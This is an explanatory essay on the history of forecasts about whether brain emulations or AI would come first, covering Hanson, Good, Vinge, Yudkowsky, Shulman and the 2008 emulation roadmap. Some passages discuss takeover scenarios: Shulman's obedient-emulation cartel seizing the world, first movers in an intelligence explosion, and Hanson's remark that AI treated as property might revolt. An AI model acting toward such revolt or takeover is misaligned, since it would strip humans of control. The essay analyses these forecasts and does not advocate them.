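The section on AI is headed "If A.I. Is Hard", and a footnote advises readers to prepare for AI arriving first as they would for uploads, by diversifying their assets and saving more. Hanson gave no date for either technology. He called the scenario "rather likely" but qualified this with "as scenarios go", so he may have meant only that it was more likely than most detailed scenarios.

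Hanson later gave more specific estimates. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said the technologies needed for emulation would probably be good enough "within roughly a century". A blog post, *The coming AI phase change* (2016), reported that he thought human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. Together, these estimates put emulation about a hundred years ahead of human-level AI.

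### Whether brain cells are easier to model than brains

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thought the order depended mainly on whether a good model of a brain cell is simpler than a good model of a brain, and he bet that it is. Engineers building an ordinary AI need a substitute for almost everything useful that a whole brain does, while those building an emulation need a substitute only for what each brain cell does, along with scans and fast computers. If cells are simple, the scans can be coarser and the computers smaller. A commenter who had spent a few semesters simulating neural networks reported the opposite, that a network with simple learning rules was much easier to model than real neurons with all their chemistry.

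The physicist Richard Jones, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on emulations, made a more basic objection. He argued that engineers design chips to keep their digital behavior separate from the physical details, but nobody designed the brain that way. Brain activity constantly alters synapses at the molecular level, so Jones thought the basic unit of biological computation was the molecule. Hanson quoted this objection in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems* and replied that evolution favours modular designs too, and that any signal processor has to keep its signals separate from the rest of its physics to work. He pointed to the 200,000 people with artificial ears, which engineers had built without modelling molecules.

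Artificial ears are weak evidence for uploads. They feed signals into a living brain, which learns to make sense of them, and they hold none of the wearer's memories. Copying a person would require capturing the lasting changes in synapses that Jones discussed, by which that person learned.

Later research partly supports Hanson's claim about individual brain cells. Nautilus' *Why AI lags behind the human brain in computational power* describes how David Beniaguev's team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained an artificial neural network to imitate a single neuron. The network had seven layers and, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, 9.2 million adjustable parameters. It was imitating an existing computer simulation of a neuron, so researchers already had equations for one, even though the network's size suggests that a neuron is very complicated.

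The fruit fly provides better evidence. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, using wiring measured in earlier studies. They gave each neuron very simple equations and assumed that cells of the same type were alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They estimated these by training versions of the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. Together, the trained models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer.

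This result supports simple cell models but is a problem for the porting argument, because the researchers had to know what the circuit was for to find the missing numbers. When they used random numbers instead, the wiring still gave accurate predictions about brightness but poor ones about the direction of motion. Few circuits in the human brain have a function as easy to specify as motion detection. The model also treated all cells of a type as identical, and doing that in a human emulation would erase the person's memories.

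Researchers have had less success with the roundworm *C. elegans*, despite having its wiring diagram. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and measured the responses of other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. A simulation based on the wiring predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, which a wiring diagram does not show.

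Researchers can often write down a simple model of a neuron but struggle to find the right numbers to put in it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the problem of inferring function from structure unsolved and write that it is unclear which biological details an emulation needs. Recordings from a small subset of neurons may offer a shortcut. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, they can show which of many possible behaviors a given wiring diagram produces. But Hanson's comparison of cells with brains left out most of the work of measurement. Moravec, who commented on a draft of the 1994 essay, had raised this problem a year earlier in *The Age of Robots*. He called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, though he allowed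 that new instruments might change that.

### Whether "hard to design" means "slow to arrive"

Hanson's case for uploads relies on the fact that people can copy something they do not understand. There are other ways to get a mind without understanding it. Evolution produced brains without a designer, and a programmer can write a training procedure that finds a program nobody could have written by hand. Hanson does not consider this possibility in his essay. AI companies now make their models by training, and researchers understand the results poorly. AI could therefore arrive early even if designing intelligence is as hard as Hanson thought.

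Funding also matters. Hanson thought an upload with an important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, would probably go crazy, so investors could earn little from one that was nearly good enough. A company with a mediocre AI, by contrast, can sell it to translate documents or write code and spend the income on a better one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. With so few people, emulation could easily take longer than AI even if it were the easier problem.

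Hanson got his long timeline for AI by comparing researchers' predictions with the progress they had seen. In surveys, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI in forty years, but researchers' estimates of recent progress in their own subfields implied a pace five to ten times slower, which would stretch the forty years to between 200 and 400. This was a sensible check on optimism, but it assumed that progress over the next decades would be about as fast as in the previous two, and the pace of AI research increased enormously.

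Hanson's premise about hardware came true. His example of an upload needed 10^15 instructions per second, and the fastest supercomputer reached a comparable speed in 2008, when no AI was close to doing general office work. About fifteen years later, AI systems could do much of it. For uploads to come first, neuroscientists would have had to finish their part of the work within those fifteen years.

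### The contract lawyer and her copies

The essay's economic argument does not depend on when uploads arrive. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends partly on what it could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy could borrow the money for its own computer and body and repay the loan.

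Hanson gave no formula, but a simple version of the lowest wage a copy would accept is

w = (r + d)K + u + c

where K is the price of the computer and body, r is the interest rate, d is the fraction of the equipment that wears out each year, u is the yearly cost of electricity and repairs, and c is the yearly cost of the comforts the upload insists on. Suppose K is $100,000, r and d are both 10%, u is $5,000 and c is $15,000. Then w is $40,000. If human contract lawyers earn $120,000, the first copy has $80,000 a year to spare, and lenders will gladly finance it and many more.

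As copies compete for work, the wage falls. Suppose clients spend $12 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, enough to pay 100,000 lawyers $120,000 each. Copying continues until the wage reaches $40,000, when the same money employs 300,000 lawyers. If another upload insists on only $5,000 of comforts, her copies will work for $30,000 and replace the first upload's copies. Cheaper hardware then lowers the wage again.

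| Who does the work | Yearly wage | Lawyers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | $120,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies of the first upload | $40,000 | 300,000 |
| Copies of an upload who wants fewer comforts | $30,000 | 400,000 |
| The same copies, with hardware at half the price | $20,000 | 600,000 |

These invented numbers lead to Hanson's main conclusions. There are more contract lawyers than before, but the human ones have lost their jobs and one woman's copies do nearly all the work. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, it would make little difference as long as the willing ones were too numerous to agree to keep wages up. Hanson expected this change to happen more slowly in trades that need diverse ideas or a lot of learning on the job. He thought a large family of identical workers might even have an advantage in contract law, because they could build a shared reputation.

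Total wealth rises even though wages fall. In the last row of the table, clients get six times as much legal work for the same money, and lenders collect interest on 600,000 computers. Whether a displaced human lawyer gains depends on what she owns. At a 10% return, she would need $1.2 million in assets to replace her salary. Hanson advised people to diversify their wealth in advance, and said that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploads.

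The same competition also selects for values. In the example, the second upload is no better at law but wins because she wants less. Hanson expected many rounds of this to favour capable people who value life even when it is hard and do not much mind if a copy runs out of money and loses its computer. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people to lend to. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because reckless copying would lose money in the long run, and comforts that made a worker productive enough would pay for themselves.

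The bioethicist James Hughes called this a "dismal, elitist utopia", and he and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson said he was making a forecast, not a recommendation. He argued that uploads would win because they cost much less, not because they were more capable, and that the only way to keep their wages well above the cost of creating them was to prevent most of them from existing. Hughes replied that most people had little confidence they would share in the gains, and favoured a basic income. Hanson asked who should receive the money, since each copy would be poor but a clan of a million copies would be rich. This is a real puzzle about uploads, but it does not answer Hughes's worry about humans. Hanson had shown that the gains could compensate everyone, but not that they would. He conceded in the essay that many people might fail to diversify and then demand help.

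### What depends on the worker being human

The wage argument applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, including an AI. An AI needs no comforts, so c drops out of the formula and the lowest wage in the first case falls from $40,000 to $25,000. Nobody has to persuade it that its life would be worth living, and its owner keeps whatever it earns above its costs. Hanson's comparison of uploads with software also fits AI companies well. He expected sellers of upload labour to charge much more than the cost of running a copy, to recover the cost of training the original.

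The predictions about values are different, because they assume copies have wishes of their own and can own money, borrow it and refuse work. Companies choose which AI models to keep running, but mainly by what customers will pay for. The social questions in the essay, such as how copies should vote and which of them to punish for one copy's crime, also arise mostly because uploads are people. Hanson did extend one political argument to AI. He thought treating uploads as property was likely to provoke them to revolt, and in a footnote he applied the same reasoning to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt".

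The sharp transition also depends on uploads being human minds. The first successful upload of a competent adult would have a wide range of human abilities from the start, and could learn other jobs as people do. AI systems, by contrast, became useful at some tasks years before others, so employers have adopted them gradually and for parts of jobs.

### Contract lawyers, programmers and janitors today

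In another footnote, Hanson wrote that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". This was a better guess than it looks, because the fastest computer at the time could have run a small modern language model. That computer, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, performed about 1.2 × 10^11 operations per second. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^10 operations to produce each word or piece of a word, so the machine could have produced about six a second. But training such a model on ten trillion words would have taken the same machine about 150,000 years.

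AI reached contract law before any upload did. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) describes a test of 30 drafting tasks in which human lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer 70%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3%. Decoder.ca's *Study Finds AI Surpasses Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025) reports that the AI tools drafted almost instantly, while the lawyers took 12 minutes on average. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers predicted a hidden contract term correctly nearly 60% of the time, and AI models did far better. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered questions about contract law, and AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, according to Leodex's *Stanford Study*. These are short written tasks, and much of a lawyer's work is negotiating, advising clients and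 taking responsibility for the result.

Employers have so far reacted mostly by hiring fewer beginners. MinterEllison became the first major Australian law firm to say that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies in Britain have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. Vacancies can fall for other reasons, however. In Hanson's model, wages would collapse across the whole profession at once. That has not happened, probably because clients still want an experienced person to check the work. Hanson has had a similar experience with language models, which he compares to research assistants who offer decent first efforts but "can't be trusted on their own", in a remark thezvi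 quotes in *AI #170*.

Hanson also predicted that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies. AI lacks them too, and job figures for the two occupations fit his prediction. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* page lists 121,200 programming jobs in 2024 and projects a 6% fall by 2034. The website New Bearings reports that programmer employment had already fallen 27.5% between 2023 and 2025. For janitors, WageDex's *Janitors and Cleaners, Except Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* cites official figures of about 2.4 million jobs and projected growth of 2%.

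AI is only part of the explanation, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics was projecting a decline in programming jobs before language models could write useful code. The bureau also counts software developers separately from programmers, and its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the wider field of computer and mathematical jobs growing 7.3% by 2035, about twice the rate for all jobs, while office and administrative jobs shrink by 4%. Projections differ even among occupations that are similarly exposed to AI. TechInformed notes that the bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5% and web development jobs to grow by nearly 4%. When programming gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, just as the clients in the example hired more lawyers when the wage fell. The extra jobs go to people as long as AI can do only part of the work.

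## Self-improving AI as the rival forecast, up to the 2008 debate

Hanson's case for uploads relied on AI being very hard to design. People who expected self-improving AI first could accept this, because they thought programmers would only have to design a seed AI, which would then improve itself.

### Good's neural network

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking before he wrote about an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published in 1965), Good (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

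Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine well beyond human level, so he also needed a reason to think anyone would build one. In 1962 the computing expert B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good replied, without explaining the figure, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

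Good considered imitating a brain neuron by neuron. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a "keynes", a unit of £100 billion named after the economist J. M. Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at that amount. A thousandth of a keynes was £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the simulation would have cost more than 300 times the likely budget.

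He favoured a very large artificial neural network working alongside an ordinary computer. Each connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger when it contributed to a successful result, and one step weaker when it went unused for long enough. A teacher would reward and punish the machine as one does a child. Good thought it could learn the meanings of words this way, without its builders first solving the problems of semantics, and he expected it to translate languages and perhaps write poetry.

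Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He guessed better about the design, since large neural networks did learn language without a theory of meaning. However, they learn mostly by predicting text, and their training calculates how to adjust each connection, whereas Good's design relied on small random steps. He based much of the design on a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories, so he was an early forecaster of brain-inspired AI as well as of self-improving AI.

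### Vinge's several routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did the most to popularize the word "singularity" for what Good had described. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He listed four ways this could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

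The list did not include copying a brain. Vinge did discuss minds that resemble ours but run much faster, as an upload might, but he called them only weakly superhuman. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. He was most interested in the changes that would come from minds that were better as well as faster.

Vinge took the number of routes as another reason to be confident that one would succeed. But he also said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, which weakens the argument because those three could fail together. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more than people generally believed, in which case computers could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge wrote that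 if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

He correctly expected human-level software to arrive some time after hardware as powerful as a brain. He also said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

Vinge thought the easiest route was probably to make people more capable with computers and networks, because "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved". A year later, Hanson argued for uploads in much the same way. Vinge thought the internet was advancing fastest of the projects he suggested and might lead to the singularity first. The internet has mattered a great deal, partly by supplying the text on which companies train AI, a use Vinge did not describe.

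### The four-year calculation

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, made the idea of a runaway much more definite. His argument appears in a message to the Extropians' mailing list by Leitl (1996), *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, who quoted it in order to disagree. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Then AIs as capable as those people take over, and they run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one year, and the next in six months. The total time in years is

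2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

The sum never exceeds four, however many terms it includes. On this reasoning, computers become infinitely fast four years after AIs reach human level. If the AIs' speed rises smoothly rather than in jumps, the figure is 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. Physical limits would prevent infinite speed, so the practical claim is that speed would rise enormously within those few years.

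The calculation assumes that a doubling always takes two years of the researchers' own time, but each doubling could be harder than the last. If each one needs r times as much research as the one before, each wait is r/2 times as long as the last, and the total wait is 2/(1 − r/2) years, provided r is below 2.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Waits between doublings | Time to infinite speed |
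|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6 months … | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 24, 18, 13.5 months … | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 24 months every time | never |
| Three times as much | 24, 36, 54 months … | never |

For computer chips, the increase seems to have been modest. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about 15% more research for each of roughly twenty doublings, which would lengthen Yudkowsky's four years to slightly less than five.

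The assumption could also fail because some of the work does not get faster when the researchers think faster. Chip makers have to build factories and run physical tests. If this takes a fixed six months of a cycle that initially lasts two years, successive doublings take 24, 15 and 10.5 months, approaching six months but never falling below it. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of the usual twenty, but this is still ordinary exponential growth, which does not become infinite in a finite time.

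Yudkowsky expanded the argument into an essay and was still revising it in 2001, when he posted *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. According to an excerpt in the 2005 blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, the essay gave 2021 as the year when the numbers for computers and brains would match. Chalmers later took 2021 as the predicted date of the singularity, but the essay, read literally, puts the singularity four years later. On either reading, the four years begin only when AIs can do research as well as people.

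Leitl rejected even the starting point. He thought the growth of computing power was already levelling off, memory was hardly getting faster, and bloated software used up most of the gains; he remembered a home computer that started in about a second. The later record of supercomputers shows he was wrong about the levelling off. His complaint about memory was better founded, because processors did spend more and more of their time waiting for data.

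Hanson made a more general objection in a 1998 reply to Vinge. An engineer that has made itself 1% smarter cannot assume that the next 1% will be as easy, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century, and computers had made chip designers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law. That September, he asked what Yudkowsky's expectations were based on, if not on comparisons with earlier growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) answered in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Nobody could test the design, because it existed only on paper.

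### Seed AI and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had designed a seed AI, which he described in a series of long web documents between 1998 and 2001. Human programmers have no built-in sense for computer code comparable to vision. He wanted to give the AI one, which it would use to understand and rewrite its own program. Unlike the AIs in the 1996 calculation, which only got faster, a seed AI would also get smarter. It could do this without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, which answers one objection to the earlier argument. No one knew how much it could gain from better software alone.

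Most of these writers also expected molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that nobody could tell whether nanotechnology or superintelligence would come first, but that either should soon lead to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would provide computers so powerful that neural networks or simulated evolution might produce AI within a few years. Bostrom thought the first superintelligences might be uploads if nanotechnology came first and the software for AI turned out to be very hard to write.

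Around 2000, Yudkowsky wanted AI to be developed before nanotechnology, partly because he feared that people would destroy themselves with nanotechnological weapons. He expected that if AI came first, it would lead to both nanotechnology and uploading. Capable AI has since arrived, but nobody has built the general-purpose nanotechnology assemblers that Drexler described.

### Birds and flying machines

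By 2007 Yudkowsky had an argument for expecting AI before emulation, and it did not depend on any doubling time. Hanson was writing an article for a special issue of IEEE Spectrum on the singularity, and he asked a mailing list of AGI researchers for the best case for rapid progress by routes other than emulation. He leaned towards emulation, and wanted arguments that should convince academics beyond the list.

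The researcher Richard Loosemore replied that AI was progressing slowly because of researchers' methods, not because it was inherently hard. He thought human-level AI might arrive in the coming decade if they studied and copied the mind's cognitive mechanisms instead of its neurons, but it did not arrive in that time.

Yudkowsky replied on 10 November 2007, according to the header Hanson quoted in his answer the next day. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever produced a desirable biological effect for the first time by imitating the biology at a low level, without understanding how it worked. He thought someone might come up with one example, but three, or a single major one, would surprise him.

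He thought the usual case for emulation wrongly treated ignorance of how intelligence works as evidence that it would stay mysterious until someone had copied a brain. He compared this to saying that because nobody knows why birds fly, engineers will imitate a bird's biochemistry before they build any other flying machine. In 1890, people could easily have imagined a machine that looked and flapped like a bird, and would have struggled to imagine one that worked differently. But that reflected what they knew at the time, and they were going to learn more.

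Yudkowsky argued that people had eventually come to understand natural abilities that once seemed mysterious, and had then designed machines by working backwards from the result they wanted. Cars do not copy the biochemistry of horses, and sonar does not copy that of bats. He thought anyone who expected intelligence to be an exception needed to point to a difference that people could have recognised at the time. Intelligence seemed mysterious and early attempts to build it had failed, but the same had been true of flight.

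He did not claim that AI would come soon. He wrote that nobody in 1880 could have known whether powered flight would arrive before 1900, but that they might reasonably have guessed that the first aeroplanes would not work like birds. In 2021 he again wrote that people had foreseen both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but had hardly ever got the timing right. His own record fits this pattern, since the date he gave in 1996 was wrong but his forecast that emulation would not come first has held up so far.

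Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, could not think of an important biological example either, and agreed that this "should give us pause". But he said that people often copy other complicated things without understanding them. They record music, port software, and duplicate devices they only partly understand, and organisations imitate each other's procedures. He thought people did this when something was complex and they mainly cared about how it turned inputs into outputs. He considered cars and sonar poor comparisons because nobody had wanted a horse's or a bat's information processing. People had perhaps never before wanted to reproduce complex biological software, so history could not show how they would do it.

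Hanson's examples are easier than emulation, though. A recording of a concert does not have to play anything new, and a programmer who ports software starts with a complete copy of it. Copying a device is closer to emulation. Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber almost part by part in the 1940s, but they already knew how aeroplanes fly. Hanson's argument that intelligence differs from transport is stronger. A car can replace a horse without having the horse's memories, but preserving a particular person requires copying that person's brain. That is a good reason to build emulations eventually, but not a reason to expect them before AI.

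Yudkowsky was right that engineers would find a way to build intelligent machines without emulating the brain, but he also expected that they would first have to understand intelligence. Training made that understanding unnecessary. In his December 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he was scathing about people who hoped to build AI without it. But even the Wright brothers relied on trial and error, testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel because the published figures were unreliable.

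### What would happen if emulations came first

A year later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. They spent more time on whether the first project to succeed would leave everyone else behind than on which technology would come first.

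Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which his team would then use to build still better ones. He understood what computers would be good for long before most people did, and he gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few important insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community.

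In *Emulations Go Foom*, posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson applied this to brain emulations. He set aside every other kind of machine intelligence, so the post is a conditional forecast.

Hanson expected that once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade. When one finally produced a sane and cooperative emulation, investment would surge, and he did not see how its closest rivals could be much more than a year behind. The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper to run, and would start selling copies once they cost well under a human wage, while competitors learned from leaks. The owners might make trillions, and one country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world.

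Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked on AI risk, thought Hanson had overlooked that a government could scan a few people with the right skills and known loyalties, and test copies of them exhaustively before trusting them. A project that had depended on thousands of experts of mixed ability could then have millions of excellent ones who all began with the same aims. If learning or experience changed a copy's values, the project could replace it with an earlier saved version. Shulman described this as a cartel with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

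Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also expected firms to choose the first people to copy for their sanity and earning power, not loyalty. Shulman replied that a government that understood the stakes would take over the firm. Hanson said these comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and argued that emulations were like any other technology that lowers costs. He thought countries would fight over them mainly if they expected to have to fight.

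Shulman also gave a simple model of how fast the leading project could improve its own emulations:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As research accumulates, e rises. If e rises in proportion to s, then s grows exponentially. If e rises more slowly, each doubling of s takes longer than the last. If e rises fast enough, the result is runaway growth like that in the 1996 calculation.

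Shulman argued that a government could set off an explosion by giving the project a large share of the country's computers. In his equation, however, ten times as much hardware only makes everything happen ten times faster. The shape of the curve depends on how e rises with s, which nobody knew. A tenfold speedup would still be a big advantage for a project already ahead.

Hanson objected that being good at making emulations does not make a firm better at improving them. A firm that used its emulations for research would forgo the income from renting them out, and competitors could pay for research too. The economist James Miller added that a promising competitor could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that while only one firm knew how to make cheap emulations, it would get far more research per dollar than anyone else, and it would have reason not to sell them because doing so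 would reveal the secret. Hanson's point holds in an ordinary market, but Shulman was describing a firm that stays out of the market until it has used its lead. Hanson himself estimated that the lead could last about a year, in which emulations running a thousand times faster than people would do a thousand years of thinking.

Shulman then posed a dilemma. He imagined that Google owned millions of copies of a programmer called Alice and wanted to delete them and run copies of Bob instead, because a new programming language had made the Alices obsolete. In Hanson's scenario, biological people keep their property only if emulations like the Alices regularly accept being deleted. Shulman argued that if owners can control emulations that well, one owner could also use an obedient population of them to take over the world. Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that people who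 can be copied easily would mind less about losing a copy.

The dilemma is strong but not conclusive. Many competing owners, backed by courts and police, might keep order even if no single owner could command every emulation. But Hanson needed emulations to be both obedient enough to give up their lives and too quarrelsome to form a cartel, and he did not show that they would be.

Shulman also asked what would stop emulations from building AI themselves. If they could do a hundred years of study in eight hours and then split into a million copies, he thought they might write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson expected AI to remain very hard even then, but allowed that such a rich society might manage it. If Shulman was right, whether emulation or AI came first would mainly affect who was in charge when AI arrived.

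### Yudkowsky's reactor

Yudkowsky agreed with much of what Shulman wrote but found emulations less interesting than AI. He called them "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and saw Hanson's scenario as a faster version of the existing world, not an intelligence explosion. He also doubted that engineers could make an emulation hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run without understanding how it worked. If they did understand it, he thought, they could also make the emulations smarter or write an AI from scratch.

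Yudkowsky compared his own scenario, an AI that rewrites its mental machinery, to the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees, though closely related to us, gained nothing from the changes that made human brains more capable. Similarly, he argued, people could not use an AI's improved thinking methods because their brains could not run them. Hanson replied that chimpanzees were left behind because species cannot pass useful genes to each other, whereas human inventions spread by imitation. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky's comparison gives a reason why humans might fall behind, but not why other AIs would.

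On 24 November Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how steady progress can lead to a sudden change. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and one split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, or about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing.

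Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With 57 layers in place, his team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, until Fermi announced that the next twelve inches would be enough. This time the radiation kept rising, with k at 1.0006, and doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, in which the radiation doubled fourteen times, increasing about 16,000-fold.

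Yudkowsky suggested thinking of k for an AI as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. An AI slightly below the threshold would need constant help from its programmers to keep improving, while one slightly above it could continue alone. He called the analogy inexact because every fission is much like the last, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time.

The story shows that a small step can have a very large effect, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks gradual research must have gradual results. It does not show that AI has such a threshold or that only one project would cross it. Fermi could also measure k as he worked, while Yudkowsky had no estimate of it for any AI. Yudkowsky later partly conceded this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he proposed that both sides write down how much further improvement they expected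 from a given investment in intelligence, so that others could check the competing assumptions against history.

### The 2011 vote

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson argued against it. According to a summary quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson thought it very unlikely that one team would find an innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world within weeks.

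LessWrong readers brought up emulation, although it was not part of the motion. One called the idea of emulations coming first "pretty crazy". Another, who was writing a survey of the subject, compared emulation to the Moon landing as it looked in about 1962, when engineers mostly had to scale up what they could already do. He thought emulation would take well over a decade.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put his claim of a win in quotation marks because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The total number of votes also fell from 85 to 65. According to one reader, this drop was attributed on the recording to more people being undecided. If so, the debate made many more people unsure than it won over to either side.

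## The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation and its dates

The comparison between emulation and the Moon landing assumes that engineers know what they have to scale up. Sandberg and Bostrom had tried to work that out three years earlier in their roadmap, which came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The participants included Hanson, Merkle and Eugene Leitl, the critic of Yudkowsky's four-year calculation. They concentrated on what people would have to scan, compute and find out, and left philosophy and economics aside.

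Sandberg and Bostrom worried that it is easy to make untestable claims about a technology that does not exist. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing such a technology should list the assumptions not yet tested in a laboratory and describe experiments that could test them. Their own list included scale separation, the assumption that detail below some level does not matter. They also assumed that neuroscientists can model the brain's parts accurately at that level, and that engineers can build a computer large enough to run the resulting model.

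Scale separation is hard to refute. If an emulation fails, its builders can always say that they left out too much detail and try again at a finer level. That excuse is weaker for small animals, which most of the roadmap's early milestones involve. One milestone was a complete inventory of the roundworm's nervous system, including its wiring and the electrical properties of every cell and synapse. Another was to train a snail or an insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation gave the trained response. This would be a strong test, because a generic model of the species should not respond that way. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately.

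### Eleven levels and a small poll

An emulation could succeed to different degrees. It might only produce the patterns of activity typical of a sleeping or waking brain. A better one would behave and learn like a normal member of its species. An even better one would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed holding a human job, being conscious and being the same person as the original, but did not try to say what those would require.

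The 2008 roadmap adapted its eleven levels of detail from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. At level 4, the model is a network of simple neurons that add up incoming signals and fire. Level 5 divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the voltage and ion channels in each one. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules.

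In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Another two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track proteins, but that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once people understood what mattered. Fiala thought capturing an individual would require at least level 4, and more likely level 6 or finer.

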